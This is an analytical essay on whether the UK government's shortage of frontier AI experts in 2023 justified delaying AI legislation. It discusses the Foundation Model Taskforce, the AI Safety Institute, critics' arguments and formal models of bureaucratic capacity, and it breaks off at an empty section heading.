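# Whether a shortage of government AI experts justified delaying UK frontier AI legislation

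## What the government decided in 2023 and how little expertise it had

In 2023 the United Kingdom chose not to legislate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Ministers argued, among other things, that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand, and they spent public money on hiring researchers to study it. When that hiring began, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was in charge, employed one frontier AI researcher. It was short of state technical expertise, meaning government or regulatory staff who can test and judge AI systems themselves without relying on what developers report.

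### Frontier AI and the March 2023 white paper

In October 2023, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. At the time this mostly meant large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The threshold rises as the technology improves, so a model that met it in 2023 no longer does. Earlier in 2023, officials mostly wrote of "foundation models", a broader term for models trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks.

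In March 2023, the UK government decided against new binding rules for AI, meaning legal duties that an authority can enforce with penalties. Its white paper (a formal statement of policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out five principles instead: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; contestability and redress. Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, were to apply the principles with the powers and resources they already had. The government called this approach non-statutory because no Act of Parliament gave the principles legal force, so neither companies nor regulators had a new legal duty to follow them. Ministers expected to introduce a duty on regulators later, "when parliamentary time allows",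 to have due regard to the principles, but said they would drop the idea if monitoring showed no need for it. That duty would have bound AI developers only indirectly.

This arrangement fitted frontier models badly, as the government more or less admitted when it wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall within the remit of any single regulator. It still judged specific action on foundation models "premature", because such action might stifle innovation, discourage people from adopting AI and distort the UK's AI sector. In the same chapter it noted that researchers had reached no consensus on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or how much they can do. It suggested one modest legal measure, a statutory duty to report models above a certain size, which officials could judge by the computing power used in training. It also acknowledged that many regulators might lack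 technical expertise in AI, so the shortage extended beyond one department.

### The Taskforce, the speech and the Institute

On 24 April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. Safety was only part of its initial remit. According to the government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the Taskforce would also build "sovereign" national capability in foundation models and promote their wide adoption, and the money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement.

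The emphasis had shifted by 18 June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, to chair the Taskforce. He would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. A key focus was now safety research ahead of an international summit that autumn, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. AI companies had also promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. Such access lets outside testers examine a model, sometimes before its release. No law required companies to provide it, so it depended on their consent.

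In September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI, though they still expected it to deliver uses of AI in public services. The Taskforce had no statute of its own and was functionally part of DSIT, whose most senior official answered for its spending under the usual Treasury controls.

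Prime Minister Rishi Sunak stated the policy most clearly at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, when he said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He took this position although he had spent much of the speech's opening on danger. He said AI might make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, help criminals and terrorists and, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, escape human control. He also said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

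Sunak gave two reasons for delaying legislation. The first was that the government believed in innovation as a matter of principle and would "always have a presumption to encourage it, not stifle it". He introduced the second with the words "in any case", and asked how the government could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He proposed instead to build the capability to understand and evaluate AI models inside government. He cited the £100 million and the researchers already recruited, and announced that the UK would establish an AI Safety Institute.

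The two grounds are independent. If the presumption in favour of innovation was enough to produce the decision, a department full of experts could have made the same one, and the shortage does not explain it. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government*, made another argument that does not depend on expertise when they responded to the speech at the Institute for Government, a think tank. They saw little to gain from domestic rules on AI development stricter than international standards, since developers could move elsewhere, although they also warned that light regulation at home might weaken the UK's influence over global rules.

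The shortage of experts bears only on Sunak's second ground, that "we" did not yet fully understand AI, and its relevance depends on whom he meant by "we". He may have meant everyone, including researchers, as the government had in March when it wrote about the lack of scientific consensus. Hiring experts would not directly fix that lack of understanding, though their research might reduce it. Or he may have meant the state. The new institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), leans towards this second meaning, stating that governments could develop effective regulation only if they understood the technology better than they did then. Sunak did not say that the government had too few experts to legislate. That argument is a reconstruction, though a fair one, from his claim about understanding and the remedy he attached to it.

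The institute opened on 2 November. It put the Taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and took over its safety research and testing. DSIT kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening national capability, Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* for *Civil Service World*. The institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and exchange information voluntarily with companies, other governments and the public. It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan also told a House of Lords committee, in a letter titled *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation.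 It has since grown well beyond its first team, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

Five days after the launch, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned bills for the coming session of Parliament, contained no AI bill. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for one in August. Wired-Gov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) carried the committee's complaint that it had called for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" to underpin the white paper's approach. The government declined even this bill, which was narrower than a law on frontier developers.

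Ministers had postponed binding rules without ruling them out. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its February response to the white paper consultation, the UK government accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures and set out a case for targeted duties on the few developers of the most capable models. But it argued that if it acted before it properly understood the risks and remedies, the country would lose some of the benefits of AI and be unable to adapt quickly to new dangers. It promised to legislate once it was confident that this was right, but gave no date.

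### How short of experts the government was

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from Hogarth's first progress report for the Frontier AI Taskforce, dated 7 September 2023. Hogarth arrived in June and found "just one frontier AI researcher", with three years of experience in the field, among DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join the department in April. The department had already said that regulating foundation models was premature in its white paper, published on 29 March.

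Hogarth contrasted the figure with a remark that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had made in May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right." Hogarth replied that this could not stay true if society was to cope with the pace of AI, and the report offered early evidence that it could change. After 11 weeks the Taskforce's researchers had over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier. By the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), on 30 October, the team was 18 weeks old and the total had reached 150 years. The Taskforce achieved this with a budget and a great deal of persuasion, and without a new law, although Hogarth called recruitment its hardest challenge so far and conceded that it could not compete on pay.

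Arguments that cite the lone researcher need to account for the date, because the department had just one in June. By the time Sunak spoke in late October, the Taskforce had, by its own count, about fifty times as much experience as the department had started with.

The Taskforce's count of its own expertise needs some care, though. "Years of collective experience" is the total number of years that team members have spent in frontier AI research. Unlike a headcount, it reflects the fact that a researcher with ten years in the field usually brings more than a newcomer. But 150 years could mean fifteen people with ten years each or fifty people with three, which would be very different teams. Hogarth did not define frontier research or explain how the total treats people who gave the Taskforce only part of their time. Yarin Gal, its research director, kept a post at Oxford. The second report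 describes the June baseline as one researcher employed "full time" but doesn't apply that condition to the later totals, so the growth may look somewhat steeper than it was. Hogarth was cautious about the measure too, writing "if this is our metric for state capacity" before claiming a tenfold increase.

The sum also leaves out most of a regulator's work, because it counts only experience of building and studying models, which is what a testing team needs. Someone who can establish that a model helps an attacker break into a network may not know how to draft a duty on its developer, investigate a breach of that duty or defend a fine in court. The total also excludes everyone outside the Taskforce, including the sector regulators to whom the white paper had given the work and any specialists in the intelligence agencies. The figures are strong evidence that DSIT had almost nobody who could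 examine a frontier model in the spring of 2023, but much weaker evidence about whether the British state as a whole could have written and administered a law.

### How a UK law comes into force

How much expertise a law requires, and by when, depends partly on how Parliament makes laws. A department first bids for a place in the government's programme of bills, and a Cabinet committee considers, among other things, whether the government could get a similar result without legislation. Both Houses then debate the bill and scrutinise it line by line. According to the UK government's *Legislative process*, this can take a few days in an emergency or about a year for a large bill. Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, turns the bill into an Act.

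An Act may have no practical effect at first. Most provisions begin after a set period, commonly two months, or on a date the government chooses. The UK Parliament's *What is an act of Parliament?* describes how Acts often set only the main principles and let ministers add the detail later through regulations, known as secondary legislation, and how different parts can start at different times. Lawyers call these separate start dates staged commencement, and the gaps can run to years. An enabling act makes heavy use of both delegated detail and staged commencement. It creates a body and its powers, and leaves most of the detail to later regulations or codes. Parliament could in principle have passed such an Act for frontier AI, let a new regulator start hiring at once, and held back the duties on developers until the regulator had the staff to enforce them.

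"We don't yet understand enough to legislate" can mean not enough to draft the bill, to write the regulations that follow or to start enforcement, and these stages may be years apart. Both sides can accept that DSIT had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023. They disagree about whether that was a reason to hire experts before legislating, or whether a law, with the powers and secure funding it can bring, was the way to get them.

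## The case for hiring experts before writing the law

The case for hiring first has four premises: a good law on frontier AI needs people in government who understand the technology; in 2023 the government had almost none; it could recruit them without a new law; and the delay would do little harm. Statements by ministers and their advisers in 2023 and early 2024 support each premise.

### The argument in its strongest form

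Asked about regulation on the day of his October 2023 speech, Sunak said the government should "first build the understanding" and move to something more practical later, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*.

Ministers feared that a badly informed law would fail to achieve its purpose, in addition to any cost to business. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told a Financial Times conference in November 2023 that there was "always a risk of premature regulation" (The Next Web, *UK won't regulate AI anytime soon, minister says*, 2023). He also argued that rushed rules might not make anyone safer (UKTN, *UK will not regulate AI in the 'short term'*, 2023). According to Mayer Brown's summary, the government still held in February 2024 that even highly targeted binding measures could come too soon (*UK government response to AI regulation consultation*, 2024).

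Suppose an Act obliges developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Someone has to decide which models the duty covers, which abilities matter and what result should stop a release. If the drafters choose badly, developers of harmless models will have to do needless paperwork, and a dangerous model could pass a test that measures the wrong thing. Good tests were also scarce. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that the frameworks for measuring the reliability of models were "very underdeveloped" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

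The claim that government had almost no experts is true of DSIT's own staff, which included one frontier researcher in June 2023, but less true of the advice available to government. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who sat beside Hogarth at the same hearing, said he felt "a little annoyed" by talk of missing expertise because he had been working with government for seven years. He had served on the AI Council, which advised ministers, and on the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. The Government Office for Science also consulted more than 50 experts for its work on frontier AI between April and September 2023, "often with unreasonable deadlines" (GO-Science, 2023).

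The premise therefore has to be about employees. An outside adviser can tell a minister what models are likely to do and comment on a draft clause, but someone who comes in for meetings can't spend weeks probing an unreleased model or question a developer's evidence month after month. If writing the law mostly takes advice on models and draft clauses, the figure of one understates how much of the necessary help the government had.

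The best supported of the four premises is that the government could recruit experts without a statute, since it had already done so. Hogarth told the Lords that after 11 weeks the Taskforce had ten people with real frontier expertise, from PhD level up to professor. He also said that private employers were offering such people ten times as much to stay. By May 2024 the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Our fourth progress report* (2024). In that report, Hogarth described the institute's core work as building the capacity to assess risks so that policymakers are informed.

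The weakest premise is that a year or two without binding rules would do little harm because the danger was distant and AI companies were cooperating. Sunak told the public that losing control of AI was not something to lose sleep over "right now", and pointed out that companies had already given the UK privileged access to their models. But his reassurance covered only the most extreme risk, and a few months later his government was more concerned. Its February 2024 policy paper acknowledged that the most capable systems had "the least coverage by existing regulation" while posing some of the greatest potential risks, in a passage quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The paper also said voluntary measures would probably prove "incommensurate to the risk", Computer Weekly reported.

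Given the time a bill needs to pass and come into force, one introduced in November 2023 would probably have protected nobody before 2025. Defenders of the delay can therefore argue that, whatever the potential risk, a law would not have prevented harm in 2024. But if a law takes years to have an effect, postponing the bill by a year removes a year of protection later, when models are more capable. The relevant danger is the one expected around 2026 or 2027, and how worried people were in 2023 is weak evidence of its size. Camrose himself warned that AI rules would have to come faster than the Online Safety Bill or the technology would have "moved on", according to PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*. He said this in the week that bill received Royal Assent, years after its origins under David Cameron.

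### Who did not understand frontier AI

Sunak's "we" could mean everyone or only the state, and the government's own people made both claims. One was that nobody understood AI. Sunak said on the day of his speech that the technology was "not fully understood even by the people who are developing" it. Camrose took the same line in the House of Lords on 14 November, borrowing a comparison from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun: to regulate AI now would be like regulating commercial air travel in 1925. He added that "we lack the evidence", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records. (The comparison is an odd one for a British minister, since Parliament had passed an Air Navigation Act in 1920.)

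The other claim was that the companies understood their models better than the state did. Hogarth argued this before the Lords committee. He said that brilliant academics had left for private companies over the previous decade, and that the state now depended on what those companies reported about their own products. He cited the "system card" that OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model, which summarised the firm's safety tests and why it thought release was appropriate. He thought the card was an earnest effort, but that relying on such reports was "not a tenable situation" for a technology this powerful.

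Only Hogarth's version describes a shortage of technical expertise in government. If companies know things that officials do not, the remedy is to hire people who can ask the right questions and to get them access to the models. Universities, companies or a government institute could carry out the research needed if nobody understands frontier models.

The two remedies also take different amounts of time. Recruitment takes months, and a minister can say when enough people have been hired. Research into frontier AI has no clear end point, because by the time scientists understand one generation of models, developers have released another. A government that waits for general understanding may wait indefinitely unless it decides in advance how much understanding is enough to legislate.

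The shortage can therefore justify only a limited delay. It was a good reason not to draft a detailed bill in June 2023, but a weaker one by the following spring, when the institute had dozens of researchers. Even then, new staff needed time to learn how government works, and most had come to test models. In February 2024 ministers set the condition that understanding of the risk "has matured", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI laws inevitable but not right for today, says UK government*. Filling every post would not meet that condition, because it concerns the state of the science.

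### Mittelstadt's objection

Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Sunak within hours. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), he called the idea that we do not understand AI and its impacts "overly bleak" and said it ignored a great deal of recent research on how AI works and how to reduce its main social and ethical risks. He also thought Sunak had the order backwards, because if government waits until it clearly understands a technology's effects, companies decide what is possible and the state can only deal with the consequences. He pointed to the European Data Protection Directive of 1995, which already contained rules on automated processing, and to non-discrimination laws. Both set out what society expects, whatever the technology can do.

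His point about existing research counts against the claim that nobody understood AI, but not the claim that government lacked experts. A department with one frontier researcher would struggle to use a large body of research, so the more research there was, the stronger the case for hiring people who could understand it.

Ministers' best reply to Mittelstadt is that he and Sunak had different risks in mind. The harms Mittelstadt stressed were near-term and social, and researchers had studied many of them for years. Much less was known about whether the newest models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a secure network. The government's paper that week, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), had the subtitle "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". Its outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine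 learning, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is often sceptical of alarm about AI.

His argument about values is harder to answer because he rejects the premise that a good law needs technical knowledge at all. Parliament did not need to know how a recruitment algorithm works to forbid employers from discriminating. The reply has to be about enforcement. Someone who suspects discrimination can compare how an employer treated two groups of applicants. A law on models that might help attackers is meant to prevent the attack, so there would be no victim and no record of treatment to compare. A regulator would have to examine the model or trust the developer's account of it. In 2023, Parliament could have banned companies from releasing models that give serious help to terrorists, but nobody in DSIT could have told whether a company had obeyed.

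Mittelstadt is right to criticise Sunak's sweeping statement, and right that a shortage of frontier researchers was a poor excuse for delaying rules on discrimination or personal data. For duties aimed at catastrophic misuse, his argument shows that Parliament could have stated the goal early, but it doesn't establish who would have checked compliance.

### What weak administrators do to a law

Political scientists have a theory of why a legislature might hold back when its officials are weak. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (2004) models how politicians delegate to a low-capacity bureaucracy. The details below come from their companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, which sets out the same mechanism for the United States.

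A legislature proposes a law, a president may veto it, and an official carries it out. Possible policies lie along a line, and each player's loss grows with the square of the distance between the result and that player's favourite point. The law sets a permitted range on the line. The official aims at a point *a*, but the result is *a* − *ω*, where *ω* is an error between −*Ω* and +*Ω*, with small errors more likely than large ones. *Ω* represents incapacity, because a larger *Ω* means results can stray further from what the official intended. If the result falls outside the permitted range, the official faces a penalty *δ* only with probability *γ*, because politicians do not catch every breach.

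Incapacity reduces the value of a law in two ways. The first, which Huber and McCarty call the efficiency effect, is that officials' errors hurt everyone. Unless a court or a politician overrides the result, these errors reduce each player's payoff by *Ω*²/6 on average, so doubling the largest possible error quadruples the loss. If the errors are large enough, even politicians who agree on what they want will prefer no new programme to one that officials will implement badly.

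Incapacity also weakens an official's incentive to comply. A competent official who dislikes the law can sharply reduce her risk of a penalty by aiming a little closer to what it permits. If her results vary widely, she may break the law however carefully she aims, so trying to obey gives her little protection and she may as well aim closer to what she wants. When the expected penalty is fairly small, the furthest a law can move her from her own preference is proportional to *γδ*/*Ω*, so doubling her incapacity halves that distance. Legislators therefore have to give a less capable official more latitude, which makes the law less valuable to them. A heavier penalty can recover some of that loss.

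The theory supports hiring experts before legislating on frontier AI. A regulator that cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one will block the wrong releases, and ministers will struggle to hold it to its instructions because they cannot tell its mistakes from disobedience. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026) argues more broadly that when agencies cannot administer programmes, laws become "merely expressions of intent". US history is also loosely consistent with the theory. Huber and McCarty note that Congress made about 240 changes to the US Code per two-year term in the decade before the civil service reform of 1883, about 340 in the decade after it, and more than 1,300 by around 1920, when merit rules covered 80% of federal staff. They do not treat this as proof, and a growing industrial economy would have produced more law anyway.

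Huber and McCarty's theory fits the British case imperfectly. They define capacity as the ability to carry out intentions, and they assume that officials and politicians know equally well which policies would work, whereas DSIT's problem in 2023 was mostly a lack of knowledge. In their model, officials also do damage only once a law is in force. That is a reason to have competent staff by the day enforcement starts, but it does not show that they must be in post before Parliament votes.

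The 2004 article, *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, also raises a problem for the hire-first side. It describes politicians in a low-capacity state as "trapped", with little incentive to reform the bureaucracy they depend on. If that held in Britain, waiting for competent administrators could mean waiting for ever. The Taskforce is evidence against this, since ministers paid for experts when no bill was imminent. But they hired those experts to test models and left open who would enforce a future law.

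### Relying on the companies for help

Without its own experts, a government in a hurry would probably have turned to the developers for expertise. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a formal model in which an agency can learn about a complex field only by monitoring a firm's efforts to regulate itself. In the model, the more complex the policy, the more the outcome favours the firm. Lawyers call this problem "complexity capture", a term Weber (2012) uses in the title of *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture*. It can happen without bribery or deception, because officials who can't work out the alternatives for themselves tend to choose among those the firm describes.

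Critics of the government warned of the same danger in 2023. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thought tech executives' conflicts of interest were too serious for them to advise on AI regulation, and that Sunak's speech sounded "curiously similar" to the industry's views. Lawrence told the Lords there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Neither was arguing for delay, but their worry is one of the better reasons for it. A law written partly by developers might have been worse than none, and harder to replace once companies had built their compliance departments around it.

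Hiring experts first reduces the government's dependence on AI companies but does not end it. The Frontier AI Taskforce drew some of its early researchers from DeepMind and Microsoft, and it could test unreleased models only with the developers' consent. Outside academics could have helped draft the law from the start, as they helped the Government Office for Science.

Delay also gives industry a way to influence the government. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* models a decision-maker who can act now or later, and a better informed party who wants her to act later, "as is often the case when firms persuade their regulators to delay interventions". The prospect of more information makes waiting look more attractive, so the informed party can prolong the delay by supplying information gradually. Voluntary access to AI models could have this effect whether or not companies intend it, because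 there is always another model to test and more to learn before legislating. This does not prove that developers were stalling in 2023, but a government delaying legislation to hire experts would have been wise to set itself a deadline.

### When waiting pays

All of this comes down to a comparison of costs and benefits. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004) treats a new law as an investment. Legislators cannot recover the cost of making a law that turns out badly, they are unsure of its future benefits, and they can usually postpone it, though at the price of whatever good it would have done meanwhile. An extension of the basic model allows for learning from putting the law into effect. Adapted to the British case, the test is that waiting pays if

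*Q* > *H* + *E*

*Q*, the gain in the law's quality, is how much more good the later, better informed Act does than the early one would have done over the same years. *H* is the harm that the early law would have prevented during the delay, minus any costs it would have imposed. *E* is the value of the expertise that only legal powers would have brought in during the delay. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, gave a small example of *E* in the same set of responses to Sunak. He said that if companies running driverless cars would not share their safety data, "there may be a need for regulation".

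The following numbers are invented, in arbitrary units of public benefit, and only illustrate how the test works. Suppose a two-year delay improves the law by 40 units. An early law would have prevented 10 units of harm a year, so *H* is 20, and its legal powers would have brought in expertise worth 5. Waiting is better in this case because the 40 units gained exceed the 25 lost. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

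| Invented case | *Q* | *H* | *E* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year delay | 40 | 20 | 5 | Wait |
| Legal powers bring three times as much expertise | 40 | 20 | 15 | Wait |
| The delay lasts four years and the extra time teaches little | 40 | 40 | 10 | Legislate |
| Parliament can cheaply correct most flaws in the early law | 15 | 20 | 5 | Legislate |

Tripling *E* does not change the answer here, because *E* would have to exceed 20, four times its starting figure. The length of the delay does change it, because harm accumulates each year while most of the benefit of hiring experts comes early. But the quickest way to reverse the result is to reduce *Q*, because waiting is valuable only to the extent that an early mistake is hard to undo. *Q* would be large for an Act that wrote a detailed test for dangerous models into statute, since the test would be hard to correct, while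 an enabling act that left the test to later regulations would put much less at risk.

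## The case that a law is how a state acquires experts

Critics of hiring experts before legislating argued that specialists would come, stay and learn to regulate if a regulator had money, powers and real work for them to do. In Britain, a regulator gets most of these through an Act of Parliament.

### What the critics asked for

The Ada Lovelace Institute made an early and detailed version of the case in *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023, three months before Sunak's speech. The institute agreed that regulators lacked technical expertise, but it treated expertise, funding and legal powers as parts of the same problem. A regulator needs to see an AI system's code and data to audit it, but some regulators, including those for education, had no power to demand them. Regulators might also have to neglect the white paper's principles if these conflicted with their existing statutory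 duties. A machine-learning specialist hired by such a regulator would have had little to examine and no authority to act on any findings.

The institute therefore wanted regulators to have a common set of powers and a statutory duty to apply the principles and report their progress to Parliament. It also wanted compulsory reporting by developers of foundation models, and funding on the scale of civil nuclear or aviation safety, where regulators spend tens of millions of pounds a year or more. It wanted hiring to go ahead before an Act was passed, and urged the Taskforce to start small projects immediately to build expertise inside government, and to get information from developers by agreement until the law required them to provide it. It disagreed with ministers about whether to start legislating while they hired.

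In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI capabilities. Tarran (2024), in *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities*, asked whether this would satisfy critics who thought the government had been "too slow" to equip regulators. It did not satisfy the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), whose associate director, Michael Birtwistle, called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands". He meant that the state had learned to watch for risks but had not given itself the powers or resources to prevent them. He compared the £10 million with the hundreds of millions a year that the country spends on safety in other critical industries.

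MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee similarly called the fund "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (May 2024). Split equally among the 14 regulators that the government had asked for AI plans, it would have given each about £714,000, which the committee calculated was 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. Microsoft's turnover is a poor measure of what a regulator needs. As a rough guess, £714,000 would pay half a dozen senior specialists for one year, with nothing left for computing power.

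The committee recommended more money for regulators and suggested a one-off or recurring levy on industry, but it did not conclude that a law had to come first. It said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved inadequate. It also asked ministers to set out the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether they had been met. Its evidence shows that regulators were short of resources, but the Treasury could have provided much of what they lacked without a new Act.

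### How a law could produce experts

An Act can let a regulator charge fees to the firms it oversees. These fees are meant to free the regulator from the yearly contest for public funds, so that it can promise specialists jobs beyond the next budget, hire more as its workload grows, and keep them when ministers cut budgets elsewhere. The Financial Conduct Authority already gets all its income this way. But fees do not guarantee freedom to hire. Ofcom, the communications regulator, also charges fees, but the government still caps its total spending. Its chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told the committee that the Treasury had imposed "a flat cash budget cap" for many years, and that more work on AI would need new resources. If the Treasury's limits still determine a regulator's staffing, fees move the cost from taxpayers to firms but do not help it hire or keep specialists.

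Legislation can also make a body permanent, which matters to someone deciding whether to build a career there. Ministers can close or merge a unit inside a department by administrative decision, whereas abolishing a statutory body usually takes legislation. The Labour government elected in 2024 planned to put the AI Safety Institute "on a statutory footing", according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. Tech Monitor reported that Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, intended to make it an arm's-length body independent of DSIT. If permanence helps to keep experts, they should stay longer after the change than before it, at similar pay. But a government can also offer security without an Act. The previous government had already promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade.

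A regulator with powers to demand information could learn things it can't learn by hiring. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), three of the four major developers had failed to give the AI Safety Institute the early access to their latest models that it requested. Even when companies agreed, testers could usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers, without seeing its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the law to compel access to models, training data and documentation. Its 2023 report also proposed that developers notify the government when they began a large training run, which would give officials time to prepare for a more capable model.

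An official who reads several companies' internal audits can learn which safety practices are normal and which are unusually weak, which she couldn't learn from any one company. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a gentler way for officials to learn on the job, the regulatory sandbox. Firms try out products under a regulator's guidance and with less risk of liability, while officials without deep technical knowledge see how AI behaves in practice. Either method has worked if officials find problems that voluntary testing missed and change their tests or guidance as a result, while a backlog of unread disclosures would be a sign of failure.

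A law could also attract experts by giving their findings legal force. An AI Safety Institute researcher who found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model could warn the developer and ministers, but neither the researcher nor ministers had a specific legal power to stop the release. A warning may still persuade a company or help the government prepare, so the Ada Lovelace Institute exaggerated when it called testing "meaningless" without the power to block dangerous models. But people who accept lower pay in order to influence events would plausibly prefer a job in which their findings have legal consequences. If so, strong candidates who turned down a post in a purely advisory body should accept a similar one at the same salary once it carries legal authority.

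Finally, Parliament can place a regulator outside the civil service and let it set its own pay. Ministers can already approve higher salaries for particular posts without legislation, so an Act would mainly make higher pay routine and harder to reverse. If more candidates accepted offers after a regulator adopted new pay scales, and the work stayed the same, that would suggest this route helps recruit experts.

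### Gailmard and Patty's model of why officials become experts

Political scientists have formalised the argument about the job. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, start from the fact that expertise takes effort to acquire, and that much of what an official learns is worth little outside government. They ask why anyone would make the effort. Their model has two kinds of official. "Zealots" care how policy turns out, while "slackers" care only about their own rewards. The legislature can't tell which is which, and both could earn more elsewhere later in their careers. Events unfold in this order:

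1. The legislature gives a new official some discretion, *D*, which lets her choose any policy *x* between −*D* and +*D*.
2. She decides whether to become an expert, at a personal cost *c*.
3. An outside shock, *ω*, changes the effect of policy, so that the outcome is *x* + *ω*. An expert learns *ω* before choosing *x*, and a non-expert does not.
4. She chooses a policy, then decides whether to stay or take a better-paid job elsewhere.
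5. If she wants to stay, she keeps her post with probability *p*. The legislature then sets her discretion again, knowing whether she became an expert.

The legislature wants an outcome of zero, while a zealot prefers another. Expertise lets her offset the shock and get closer to what she wants, but only as far as *D* allows. If *D* is zero, she has to choose *x* = 0 whatever she knows, so her expertise gains her nothing.

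Slackers never become experts, because the outcome does not matter to them, and they leave when better pay is available. Rearranged slightly, the condition for a zealot to invest is

*G*₁ + *p*[*G*₂ − (*w* − *r*)] > *c*

*G*₁ is the benefit she gets from using her expertise in the first period. *G*₂ is how much better, by her own standards, she expects policy to be if she stays and has an expert's wider discretion than if someone new replaces her. Outside pay is *w* and government pay is *r*, so she gives up *w* − *r* by staying. Gailmard and Patty assume that *G*₁ is smaller than *c*, so a short spell in government never justifies the effort.

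Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 10, *G*₁ is 6, *G*₂ is 9 and the pay sacrifice is 3. An official who is certain of keeping her job gets 6 + (9 − 3) = 12, which is more than the cost of 10, so she becomes an expert. If she has only an even chance of keeping it, she gets 6 + ½(9 − 3) = 9 and does not become one. She also gets only 9 if her job is secure but the pay sacrifice doubles to 6, since 6 + (9 − 6) = 9.

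Discretion also has a drawback for the legislature, because zealots use it to pull policy towards their own preferences. When the value of expertise outweighs this drawback, the legislature gives proven experts at least as much discretion as newcomers, and generally gives newcomers an intermediate amount before it knows who will become an expert. This supports the law-first side, because in the model a legislature that wants experts grants some authority before it has them. Gailmard and Patty add that giving newcomers less than the optimal amount would not help, and might drive zealots out sooner. The experts who stay have strong views about policy, so they write that the legislature can have "either politicized competence or none at all".

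Parts of the model fit AI specialists well. The pay gap in 2023 was large, and many specialists who accept a public salary presumably care about the work. In the model, expertise is worth acquiring only when the effects of policy are uncertain, as they are with frontier AI.

The model's assumption about skills fits AI less well. AI researchers learn most of their craft in universities and companies, and the wider job market already rewards them for it. Gailmard and Patty set such portable skills aside, so their model does not describe the government's first problem in 2023, which was attracting people who were already experts. Their results still apply if even part of an official's skill is specific to government, and judging whether a developer has met a legal duty or building a case for a fine is that kind of skill. The model is therefore better evidence that a law would help researchers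 become regulators than that it would attract them to government.

Portable skills also make officials harder to keep. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) model pay and promotion in public agencies, and find that keeping motivated experts requires quite different policies when private employers also value what officials learn. An AI regulator would face this problem, since a few years of examining several companies' models might make an official more attractive to all of them.

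The Taskforce could let researchers choose what to test without a statute, and that may be enough discretion for someone who mainly wants to do safety research. But ministers had no power over model releases to delegate, so a researcher who wanted that kind of influence would have needed an Act. She might also be more worried about AI than most MPs. In the model, if officials' views differ too much from the legislature's, the legislature gives them no discretion and nobody becomes an expert.

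### Objections to legislating first

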